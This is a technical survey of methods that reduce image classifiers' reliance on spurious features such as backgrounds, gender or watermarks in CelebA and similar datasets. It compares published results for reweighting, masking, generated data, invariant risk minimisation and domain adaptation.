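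*Decompose-and-Compose* reached 81.9% worst-group accuracy on the CelebA test set, against 41.7% for ERM and 88.3% for deep feature reweighting. Much of its gain over ERM may come from retraining the last layer on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, rather than from mixing images. MaskTune, which hides the important region instead, reached 79.4% with the same balancing, and the 2.5-point gap amounts to four or five blond men in the test set. *Decompose-and-Compose* notes that CelebA doesn't fit its method, because hair volume is correlated with hair colour and occupies the same pixels. On Waterbirds, where the bird and background occupy separate regions, the method matched deep feature reweighting at 92.3%.

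### Hiding the region that carries the cue

In *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens obscure the misleading part of the image without changing its composition. They first train a small network to predict the misleading attribute from a single 32 by 32 pixel patch of a 128 by 128 pixel face picture. If the network is confident, the patch must contain information about the attribute. For each pixel, they average the network's confidence over all the patches that cover it, which gives a map of where the attribute shows. Unlike an explanation map, this map describes the data and does not depend on which features a particular classifier uses.

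They then grey out or add random noise to the regions of the training images that the map marks. The map can be specific to each image or averaged over many. Averaging works for CelebA because the faces are aligned.

De Coninck and colleagues' CelebA experiment reverses the standard task by using "Male" as the label and blond hair, eyeglasses, smiling or a hat as the spurious feature. Each training set has 3,000 men, none with the feature, and 3,000 women, of whom 2,000 have it. A rule that uses only this feature is right on 83% of the training images but on only half of a balanced test set. They report that the targeted noise reduced the harm from this bias.

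The method could be adapted to backgrounds, but the choice between filling them with noise or grey would matter. With noise, a classifier could still use the background's average colour. Grey removes that colour but leaves the network unprepared for real scenery, as happened when Kirichenko and colleagues trained on birds against plain grey.

### Generating the missing images

Another option is to generate new training images rather than rearrange existing ones. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) does this without labels for the spurious feature. It clusters the training images of each class by their CLIP features, which is intended to group images that share a shortcut. Each cluster gets its own artificial word, and the image generator Stable Diffusion learns to produce images from prompts that combine the class name with that word.

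The method then merges clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing, since a common type of image split into many small clusters would otherwise look rare. The generator makes as many new images as the training set contains, choosing smaller clusters more often. If a class had one cluster of 900 images and another of 100, the small one would supply 90% of that class's new images. The method trains a ResNet-50 on the real and generated images by ERM. Finally, the generator makes a small set with the same number of images for every merged cluster, and the method refits the last layer on it.

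On the blond-hair task, with gender as the spurious feature, Luo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 44.6% for ERM and 78.0% for MaskTune, the best earlier method that used no group labels. Their experiments with parts of the method locate the gain:

| Version, CelebA blond-hair task | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM on the real images | 44.6% |
| ERM with generated images from a plain prompt added | 44.1% |
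| ERM with generated images from rare clusters added | 49.8% |
| ERM on the real images, last layer refitted on 564 generated images | 82.6% |
| Full method | 85.7% |

The thousands of added training images account for about five points, while refitting one layer on a few hundred generated images accounts for 38. This confirms that the ERM network had already learned hair colour and that the balanced set for the refit can be artificial. Refitting on real validation images gave only 62.8% in this comparison, compared with the 88.3% originally reached by deep feature reweighting, because Luo and colleagues left out that method's repeated sampling and weight penalty.

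The 564 images come from 47 merged clusters with 12 images each. Some clusters may correspond to a kind of backdrop, in which case the refit would also weaken a background cue. Others may reflect pose or lighting, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They measured accuracy only for groups defined by gender, so the effect on background dependence in CelebA is unknown. On Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, the full method reached 89.5%.

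### Five corrections compared on scarce data

Most of these scores come from large datasets with plenty of validation images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared five corrections in harder conditions. All but one task had 800 training and 200 validation images, with an equally strong spurious correlation in both sets. The other task used a small medical dataset unmodified. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights by ERM, then applied every correction to the same network.

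Two tasks use CelebA. The label in the first is "Smiling", and a watermark added to the lower right corner is more opaque on most smiling pictures. The label in the second is blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Each task has a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of images, which leaves two minority groups, each with 8 training and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, the spurious feature is evenly split in one class and has the same value in 98% of the other, which leaves one minority group of the same size.

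Group DRO changes the weight of training images, and deep feature reweighting refits the last layer. P-ClArC finds the direction *v* that encodes the spurious feature inside the network, projects it out and fine-tunes the later layers. RR-ClArC adds the penalty λ(∇*f* · *v*)² to the loss, where ∇*f* is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its internal features. This reduces how much the output changes when the features move along *v*.

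The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters the training images. It uses the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer to edit each picture until the biased network, called the student, changes its prediction. A teacher, who in practice would be a human expert, then judges the new picture. If the student now predicts "smiling" because the watermark has become bolder, while the mouth is unchanged, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and the picture joins the training set. If the person does smile in the new picture, the method discards it, because such pictures usually belong to groups that are already large. The method then trains the last layer on the enlarged set.

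The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies, which was the main measure, followed by worst-group accuracy. The four methods that use group labels had the true ones:

| Method | Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, asymmetric | Blond, symmetric | Blond, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.3 / 7.3 | 59.4 / 1.0 | 72.7 / 38.2 | 76.2 / 40.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 57.5 / 34.1 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 76.9 / 41.8 |
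| Group DRO | 56.3 / 4.8 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 77.2 / 43.0 |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 / 27.6 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 77.1 / 55.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 / 32.6 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 79.6 / 51.2 | 86.6 / 84.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation has the highest average in every column. The worst groups in the blond-hair tasks are too small to distinguish it from RR-ClArC. The smallest test group has 165 images, so sampling noise alone gives a standard deviation of nearly four points.

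Another of the study's tasks has an actual background cue, the brightness behind a square in artificial images. In the symmetric version of this task, worst-group accuracy was 1.8% before correction, 4.8% with deep feature reweighting, 53.6% with RR-ClArC and 88.3% with counterfactual knowledge distillation. Counterfactual knowledge distillation had no effect on average group accuracy in one version of a tissue-sample task, where the spurious feature was the colour cast of images from two hospitals. Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

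### Why counterfactual knowledge distillation did best

In the CelebA tasks, the other methods had to learn about a minority group from eight real images, which the network had memorised in three of the four versions. In those three, deep feature reweighting refitted the last layer on 32 images that the network already classified perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. Counterfactual knowledge distillation produces new minority images, up to four for every original, and places them just across the student's decision boundary, where its errors are. Unlike Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, it can work even when the spurious feature matches the label in every training image.

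The comparison also favours counterfactual knowledge distillation in some ways. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote the study, led the work that introduced the method. Its teacher was trained on a balanced version of the same data, which gave it knowledge the other methods lacked. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse training images, against the advice of Kirichenko and colleagues. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that already fitted its data. Delzer and Bender say they made these choices to give every method the same network and images, but the results are weak evidence of how the methods rank when data are plentiful.

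### When the group labels have to be inferred

In practice, the training images may have no labels for the spurious feature, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. This method computes an explanation map for every image and groups similar maps, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one way of reaching a decision. A person then inspects and names the clusters. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the cluster boundaries by hand.

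Among the CelebA tasks, only the symmetric smile task gave labels good enough to use, and even these were poor for the minorities. SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the two minority groups, but only 6 of them belonged there. The results with true and inferred labels were:

| Method, symmetric smile task | Average, true labels | Average, inferred | Worst group, true labels | Worst group, inferred |
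|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | 57.5% | 54.0% | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| Group DRO | 56.3% | 59.6% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| P-ClArC | 65.9% | 64.6% | 27.6% | 34.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 57.0% | 32.6% | 12.6% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses no group labels, and its scores stay at 79.6% and 51.2%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose by 36 percentage points with the worse labels, which is hard to explain except by chance in model selection.

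On the blond-hair tasks, SpRAy gave no usable gender labels, and its clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of the person's gender. Delzer and Bender infer that background colour was correlated with blond hair in their selection of 1,000 images. Along with the background concepts that Vitry and colleagues found, this is one of the few direct signs that a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA responds to background colour. The evidence is weak because people judged the clusters by eye from plots, a correlation can arise by chance in so small a sample, and the explanation maps may differ with the backdrop even if it hardly affects the prediction. Without background labels, Delzer and Bender did not test the cue further.

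### Why model selection was unreliable

Every correction has settings, and researchers usually choose them by trying many combinations and keeping the one that does best on validation images. In the CelebA tasks, each minority group had two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the result on one of those images changed the average accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points.

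Suppose a corrected network classifies 40% of a minority group correctly. It gets both validation images right with a probability of 0.4², or 16%. If an experimenter tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets both right is

$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 97\%$$

The errors of networks from one search are not fully independent, so the true chance is lower, but a long search still tends to select networks that scored well by luck. P-ClArC had this problem on the asymmetric blond-hair task, where a projection at the sixth layer did best on the test images but one at the first layer did best on the validation images. On the smile task with inferred labels, the RR-ClArC network that ranked first in validation did far worse than the best network found with true labels, while the one that ranked twelfth would have done about as well.

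Counterfactual knowledge distillation avoids relying on these two images by using the teacher again to select the final model. The selection is based on the share of altered pictures in which the teacher agrees that the label has changed. There are four altered pictures for each of the 1,000 originals, so this share is based on up to 4,000 judgements. However, it depends on the quality of the teacher and the altered pictures, and the altered pictures of tissue samples were hard to judge.

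### What each method has to know in advance

No method works without some knowledge of the problem, but the kind of knowledge differs:

| Method | Knowledge needed before training | Training images that break the link |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | That the cue lies in the background, and rough outlines of the foreground in a few hundred images | Not needed |
| *Decompose-and-Compose* | That the core and spurious features lie in different regions, and group labels for the validation images | Not needed |
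| Targeted noise | Which attribute is misleading, and labels for it | Not needed |
| *SAGE* | None about the cue, but the clusters must happen to capture it | At least a few |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A teacher who can label altered pictures correctly | Not needed |

The entry for *SAGE* is an inference from how the method works. A generator can make more pictures of a rare cluster, but a combination that never occurs has no cluster. Counterfactual knowledge distillation requires the least knowledge of the cue, since the teacher only has to recognise a smile. It takes the most computing time of the five methods in the reproducibility study, because a diffusion model has to alter every picture.

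### What a background swap would require on CelebA

AutoBackSwap fits the question about CelebA backgrounds best, but faces differ from birds in ways that affect the method. The hand-drawn CelebAMask-HQ masks could replace the detector for about 24,000 training images, if they are spread evenly over the official split. The other training images would need a detector trained on those masks. It would have to be finer than the one for Waterbirds, because the background in CelebA is a strip around the head. On a 178 by 218 pixel crop, a 16 by 16 grid has patches of about 11 by 14 pixels, so many background patches would also contain hair.

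The mask errors that distort a swap test would also affect training on the blond-hair task. Blond strands left in a background that is then placed behind a dark-haired person would teach the classifier to ignore a little of the core feature. A rim of the old backdrop around the person would preserve the link between background and hair colour. Using two thresholds, as in AutoBackSwap, deals with both errors but removes some hair at the edge, which hardly matters for "Smiling".

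To complete the backgrounds, an inpainting network would have to invent most of the picture, because the person fills most of the frame. But the faces are aligned, so the new person would cover nearly all of the invented area. Only the places where the old outline extends beyond the new one would remain visible, and filling them with the average colour of the strip may be enough. The rotations and shifts that AutoBackSwap applies to birds would need to be much smaller, or the shoulders would separate from the bottom edge of the frame.

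Each replacement background should come from a random person's image, whatever their hair colour or gender. On Waterbirds, drawing backgrounds from all images regardless of label worked almost as well as balancing them, with worst-group accuracies of 93.1% with the minority groups and 91.7% without. On CelebA, random backgrounds would also break any link between background and gender. Lighting is harder to randomise, because a face lit by a studio flash keeps its highlights when pasted onto a street at night. If photographers light blond people differently, the swap would leave that cue on the face and hair.

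Photographs with swapped backgrounds would also still show signs of gender, so worst-group accuracy on blond men might not improve even if the classifier stopped using the background entirely. An experimenter could measure the effect of swapping by training one classifier on the original photographs and another on the swapped ones, then comparing their background gaps on people absent from training. A third classifier, trained on people pasted back onto their own backgrounds, would show how much of any change came from the cutting and pasting.

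## Does removing the dependence improve accuracy in unseen domains?

Removing a classifier's dependence on a spurious feature can raise its worst-group accuracy on CelebA's own test set, as reweighting does for gender. It can also raise accuracy in a domain absent from training, such as phone pictures for a classifier trained on celebrity portraits. In experiments, the gains are large when the new domain contains familiar kinds of picture in different proportions, but small or absent when the pictures are of a new kind. The CelebA experiments use gender, hats, neckties or colour as the spurious feature, so the evidence on backgrounds again comes from other datasets.

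### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, in 2019 as a method for domain generalisation. It needs at least two training domains in which the spurious feature goes with the label to different degrees, and it looks for features for which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. If Φ turns an image into features, *w* is a classifier on those features and *R^e* is the average loss in domain *e*, the objective is

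$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

The condition excludes features whose best use differs between domains. For example, in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

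The best weight for a cue that is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For shape this is 1.10 in both training domains, but for colour it is 2.20 in one and 1.39 in the other. No single weight for colour is best in both, so IRM's condition excludes colour. ERM pools the two domains and gives colour a weight of about 1.73, more than shape's 1.10, so its predictions follow colour whenever the two cues disagree. Its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% in the test domain.

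The condition is hard to enforce because it puts one minimisation inside another. The practical version lets Φ produce the score directly and adds a penalty for each domain:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

In IRM's penalty, the derivative for a domain is zero if rescaling the score would not lower the loss there. A rule that uses only shape has no penalty. A rule that uses only colour, with the pooled weight, has a derivative of −0.087 in one training domain and +0.087 in the other, and the squares add up to a penalty of 0.015λ. But its total loss is 0.28 lower than the shape rule's, so IRM selects shape over colour only if λ is above about 19. Choosing λ on validation images from the training domains would give a smaller value, because colour is still useful there.

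Applying IRM to the backgrounds in CelebA would require two sets of portraits in which the correlation between background and label differs in strength. If the correlation were equally strong in both sets, the same weight on the background would be best in both, and IRM would treat the background as a stable feature.

### How IRM and other methods compare with ERM

Ye and colleagues compared IRM and 14 other methods with ERM in OoD-Bench. For CelebA they used the blond-hair task, with gender as the spurious feature, and built three domains. They describe the subset as 27,040 images, but the group sizes they list add up to 49,980:

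| Domain | Blond men | Blond women | Non-blond men | Non-blond women | Accuracy of a rule using only gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 462 | 11,671 | 11,671 | 462 | 96.2% |
| Training 2 | 924 | 11,209 | 11,209 | 924 | 92.4% |
| Test | 362 | 362 | 362 | 362 | 50.0% |

They also used NICO, where the task is to tell animals from vehicles and the background is the spurious feature. In training, most animals are in forests or on grass and most vehicles are on snow or beaches, so a rule that uses only the background is right on more than 95% of the images. In the test domain the link is reversed, and the same rule is right on 10%.

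The table gives test accuracy for six methods. VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains, MMD makes the features of different domains similarly distributed, and during training, RSC hides the features the network relies on most. The last column averages accuracy over four datasets with a strong diversity shift, such as PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

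| Method | CelebA blond hair, gender cue | NICO, background cue | Colored MNIST, colour cue | Datasets with diversity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.2% | 72.1% | 29.9% | 70.5% |
| IRM | 85.4% | 73.3% | 60.2% | 70.3% |
| VREx | 87.3% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.5% | 71.0% | 32.5% | 68.9% |
| RSC | 85.9% | 74.3% | 28.6% | 71.1% |
| MMD | 86.0% | 68.9% | 50.7% | 69.7% |

IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST but did not help on CelebA. Of the 15 methods, ten did worse than ERM on CelebA by more than ERM's margin of error, and none did better by that much. This was despite Ye and colleagues generously choosing each method's settings on images from the test domain. Group DRO also gained far less than on the standard benchmark, probably because its groups here are the two training domains, and most blond people in both are women.

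Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods remain vulnerable to spurious correlations. Another possible explanation is that ERM left little room for improvement. It scored 87.2% in a domain where gender does not help predict blond hair, and two people who labelled the same CelebA images disagreed about blond hair on about 10% of them.

ERM's accuracy on NICO was also far above the 10% accuracy of a rule that uses only the scene, so the networks had learned a lot about animals and vehicles. RSC's lead of about two points is within the sampling error, because the test domain has only 400 images.

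RSC and MMD ranked above ERM under diversity shift and below it under correlation shift, while VREx and Group DRO did the reverse. No method was consistently better than ERM on both. Terra Incognita, one of the four datasets with diversity shift, consists of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, so every new camera brings a new background. ERM scored 42.6% there, IRM 42.0% and Group DRO 36.8%.

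### Conditionally invariant components

IRM requires the best prediction from a feature to be the same in every domain. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, use a related condition, in which a feature φ(*X*) must have the same distribution within each class in every training domain *m* and in the target domain *T*:

$$P^{(m)}\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big)=P^{(T)}\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big)$$

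The two conditions differ when the classes become more or less common. Suppose the corners of the mouth are raised on 90% of smiling people and 10% of others, in every domain. If half the people in a domain are smiling, 90% of those with raised corners are smiling. If one person in ten is smiling, the figure is 50%. The feature satisfies Wu and colleagues' condition, but the best prediction from it changes. Their method corrects for this by reweighting the classes.

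Methods that use unlabelled pictures from the target domain often require only that the overall distribution of features match between domains. A background cue can meet this requirement and still be harmful. For example, blue and grey backdrops may stay equally common while the hair colours they appear with swap between domains. Wu and colleagues call such a feature "label-flipping".

They also use the invariant features to detect failures without target labels. For example, if a classifier based on invariant features is wrong on 10% of the target pictures, and another classifier disagrees with it on 35% of them, the other classifier must be wrong on at least 25%. This would make it possible to detect a CelebA classifier's failures on a new collection of portraits before anyone had labelled it.

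One of the CelebA tests in this work uses "Smiling" as the label and has domains that differ in whether the pictures are in colour or black and white. Removing colour preserves the shape of the mouth but not the redness of lips and cheeks. Because it affects the whole picture, the test measures dependence on colour in general. Converting only the background to black and white would isolate dependence on background colour.

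### Hats and neckties as spurious features

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) built two further tests from CelebA in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. In CelebA-HB the label is "No_Beard" and the spurious feature is wearing a hat, while in CelebA-NS they are "Smiling" and wearing a necktie. Each test is modelled on Colored MNIST and has three domains, where the correlation between the feature and the label is +90%, +80% and −90%. Models are trained on two domains and tested on the third, and the hardest case is testing on the −90% domain.

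Their method first trains a network to guess which domain an image comes from, given its label:

$$\min_{G,\,D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,e}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(D(G(x),y),\,e\big)\Big]$$

Here *G* turns the image into a short list of numbers, *D* predicts the domain *e* from that list and the label *y*, and CE is the standard classification loss. Since the domains differ only in how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, *G* has to extract that feature to do well. In the hardest case, the hat agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, so even a model that detects hats perfectly can identify the domain only 55% of the time. The extracted numbers still separated people with and without hats into visible clusters.

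The second stage pairs each training image with the image that is closest to it in these numbers but has the other label. A bearded man in a hat, for example, gets a beardless partner in a hat, so the hat no longer predicts the label. The method applies the same pairing to the validation images, then trains by ERM. The results on CelebA-HB show what each step contributes:

| Method | Tested on +90% | Tested on +80% | Tested on −90% |
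|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.3% | 71.8% | 16.8% |
| ERM, paired validation images | 68.3% | 71.6% | 37.4% |
| ERM, paired validation and training images | 68.1% | 69.3% | 61.0% |
| IRM | 65.9% | 70.0% | 20.4% |
| IRM, paired validation images | 66.0% | 71.1% | 47.4% |

Changing only the validation images raised accuracy on the −90% domain by 21 points for ERM and 27 points for IRM. IRM's poor results therefore come partly from choosing its settings on images where the spurious feature still predicts the label. On CelebA-NS, the full method raised accuracy on the −90% domain from 21.1% to 59.9%.

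Li and colleagues achieved large gains without using any image from the test domain, but the correlations are probably much stronger than those of a natural background cue. The full method also averaged only 66.1% over the three domains, while an ERM network tested on images with the same mixture as its training images scored 83.6% on CelebA-HB.

### Two gains that come apart

The "unseen" domains in these CelebA tests contain the same kinds of photograph as the training domains, in different proportions. Breaking the link between a cue and the label does not teach a network to recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, and Li and colleagues' method made no improvement on datasets with a diversity shift. It scored 84.8% on PACS, against 85.5% for ERM, and 65.7% on Office-Home, a set of household objects in four styles, against 66.5% for ERM.

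Large pretrained models gave the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues kept the image models CLIP and EVA fixed and trained only a final linear layer on each dataset. The figures are averages over the test domains:

| Method | PACS, new styles | Office-Home, new styles | CelebA-HB, hat cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 66.5% | 52.0% |
| Final layer on CLIP | 98.4% | 88.3% | 53.8% |
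| Final layer on EVA | 98.7% | 90.7% | 53.6% |
| Direct-effect risk minimisation | 84.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

CLIP and EVA date from 2022 or earlier, and newer models probably recognise unfamiliar styles better. That would not remove the problem with the hat, because the final layer would still be trained on images in which the hat predicts the label. Even if a model represents hats and beards separately, the final layer can use either feature.

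When a CelebA classifier is used on phone pictures, the background may relate to the label differently than in training, and the pictures themselves may also differ from the training images. Balancing the groups would help only with the first problem.

### Adapting with unlabelled pictures

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report a much larger gain on the blond-hair task, but their method uses unlabelled pictures from the target domain. They train on non-blond women, non-blond men and blond women, and use 1,387 unlabelled pictures of blond men as the target domain.

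The method trains a network on the labelled images and uses it to turn each picture *x* into features *z*(*x*). It then draws ten random samples from the labelled images and fits a simple classifier to each, which gives ten opinions *p_k*(*x*) on every target picture. The final classifier *f* learns from a weighted mixture of these opinions, and must do well even for the worst mixture and the worst small change in the features:

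$$\min_{f}\ \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{target}}\left[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\epsilon_1}\ell\Big(f(z'),\ \textstyle\sum_k\beta_k\,p_k(x)\Big)\right]$$

The weights β must stay within a distance ε₂ of equal weights. Accuracy on the target group was:

| Method | CelebA, blond men (gender cue) | Waterbirds, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.5% | 48.4% |
| CORAL, which aligns feature distributions | 31.7% | 50.9% |
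| New method, tuned without target labels | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| New method, tuned with a few target labels | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Group DRO, trained with target labels | 89.3% | 90.6% |

All nine existing adaptation methods in the comparison did worse than ERM on CelebA, which fits the warning about cues that look invariant without labels. The new method's gain is large but should be interpreted with care, because every person in the CelebA target domain is blond and a classifier that called everyone blond would score 100%. Target accuracy therefore does not show whether the adapted classifier still recognises non-blond men. The same applies to Waterbirds, where every target image shows a waterbird.

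The size of the gain is also surprising, because none of the ten random samples contains a blond man, and all ten should have much the same bias. On Colored MNIST, where the cue is colour, the method reached only 7.5%. Because the method requires images from the target domain, the result is evidence about domain adaptation, not domain generalisation.

### Tests on other face datasets

A test on a different face dataset comes closer to the practical question, because the photographs themselves change. Deviyani (2022), in *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision*, a student project, trained classifiers for age, gender and ethnicity on the UTKFace photographs. She balanced the training data in several ways, including generating new faces, and tested the results on two other collections. The accuracies of the best models were:

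| Attribute | UTKFace | LFWA+ | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.7% | 91.0% | 83.3% |
| Age | 91.3% | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| Ethnicity | 87.2% | 74.1% | no labels |

The drop in accuracy varies a great deal. Gender accuracy hardly changed between UTKFace and LFWA+ but was 8.4 points lower on CelebA. Deviyani found that balancing the training data reduced the drop, but she did not alter the backgrounds, so her results do not show whether they caused any of it. Lighting, pose, image quality and the meaning of the labels all differ between the datasets. CelebA records age only as "Young" or not, so some of the lost accuracy on age may come from converting between label sets.

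These classifiers learned from UTKFace, so they also can't show what a network learns from CelebA. LFWA is well suited to testing classifiers trained on CelebA, because Liu and colleagues labelled both datasets with the same 40 attributes. An experimenter could train "Smiling" classifiers on original, background-swapped and pasted-back CelebA portraits, as in the proposed swap experiment, and compare their accuracy on LFWA.

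### When removal costs accuracy

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang make the most direct case against removing spurious features. When training data is limited, a spurious feature can carry information about core features that the examples barely cover.

In their smallest example, the target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Two models fit this example with the smallest possible weights. The model trained on only the core features predicts 2*z*₁, with no weight on *z*₂. The model also trained on *s* splits the weight equally between *z*₁ and *s*, so it predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. Removing *s* makes predictions worse when α is between 0 and 4, because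 the weight α is then closer than 0 to the correct value of 2.

Khani and Liang then tested a small network on CelebA with 1,000 labelled images. The label was lipstick and the spurious feature was earrings, so the result doesn't concern backgrounds:

| Group | Share of images | With the earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
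| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by one point, raising it for two groups and lowering it for the other two. But that average applies to a domain with the same mixture of groups as the training data. If the four groups were equally common, accuracy would be 73.3% with the feature and 77.6% without it. Removal therefore lowers accuracy in the original domain but raises it in a domain where earrings don't predict lipstick, as the break-even calculation for backgrounds suggests.

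The experiment has two other limits. The network received the earrings label as well as the photograph, so removing the feature meant withholding the label while the earrings stayed visible. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the loss of accuracy shrank as training data increased, so it may be smaller when training on all of CelebA.

Khani and Liang also propose a remedy, in which the model with the spurious feature labels 50,000 unlabelled images and a model without the feature is then trained on these and the original 1,000. Average accuracy rose to 83.2%, almost the original figure, while accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick stayed at 58.7%. Unlabelled portraits are easy to collect, so removing the feature need not permanently lower average accuracy.

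### When removing one cue strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that suppressing one shortcut often makes a classifier rely more on others. They tested this on UrbanCars, a set of composite images labelled by whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, and so does a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues agree with the label in 90.25% of these images, exactly one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%.

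Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the rare images in which the background and the object both mislead, so it cannot show which of the two cues a classifier uses. Li and colleagues instead measure how much accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the object is unusual, and when both are. Several methods designed to remove shortcuts reduced one of the first two drops but increased the other.

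One reason for this is the preference for small weights. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit it are 2/3 on each feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the smallest weights on the other two to 1, so the remaining spurious feature has 50% more influence. In their CelebA experiment, removing hair colour as a cue for lipstick lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

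Ordinary photographs also contain several cues. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a faint watermark in Chinese characters. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced this fall from 26.7 to 17.3 percentage points, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points instead of 40. The altered textures therefore weakened the shortcut by one measure and strengthened it by the other.

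On CelebA, a classifier trained on swapped backgrounds might similarly rely more on gender or hair length. Its background gap would shrink while its accuracy on blond men fell. Li and colleagues propose treating all the known cues together, with a different kind of image alteration for each. Their method needs a list of the cues but no labels for them. For blond hair, the list would include at least background and gender, and probably hair length. Gender is hard to alter without also changing the hair.

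### Adapting a cue instead of removing it

A background cue whose link to the label reverses in a new domain is still informative if the classifier accounts for the reversal. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to learn the new link from unlabelled images. The method starts with a classifier that uses only stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and uses it to predict labels for images from the new domain. It then measures how the unstable feature correlates with those predictions and corrects for their errors.

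Let Ŷ be the guess, ε₁ the share of positive cases that it gets right and ε₀ the share of negative ones. If the stable and unstable features are independent within each class, the true link with the unstable feature *u* is

$$P(Y=1\mid u)=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid u)+\varepsilon_0-1}{\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-1}$$

Suppose the mouth indicates whether someone is smiling with 75% reliability, and each guess is drawn at random using that probability. The guesses are then right 62.5% of the time. If only 10% of the people in front of bright backdrops in the new domain are smiling, the guesses will mark 40% of them as smiling. The formula recovers the correct 10% without any true labels: (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10. The classifier can then treat a bright backdrop as strong evidence against a smile.

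In a simulation with these reliabilities, ERM, which used the unstable feature as it had in training, scored 9.9% in the new domain. IRM, which ignored the feature, scored 74.9%. The adapted classifier, which used the feature as it relates to the label in the new domain, scored 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%.

This objection applies only to permanent removal, because the method must start with a classifier that ignores the unstable feature. It also needs a batch of images from the new domain, so it can't help with the first few images. The independence condition is doubtful for portraits, since a studio light brightens the face and the backdrop together. The condition may be stricter than necessary, though, because the method still scored 88.6% in a second simulation that violated it.

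The gains are smaller on real images. On PACS, with sketches as the unseen domain, ERM scored 65.4% and the adapted classifier 71.8%. The same classifier scored 69.7% before adaptation, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the training method and one-third from adapting the unstable features.
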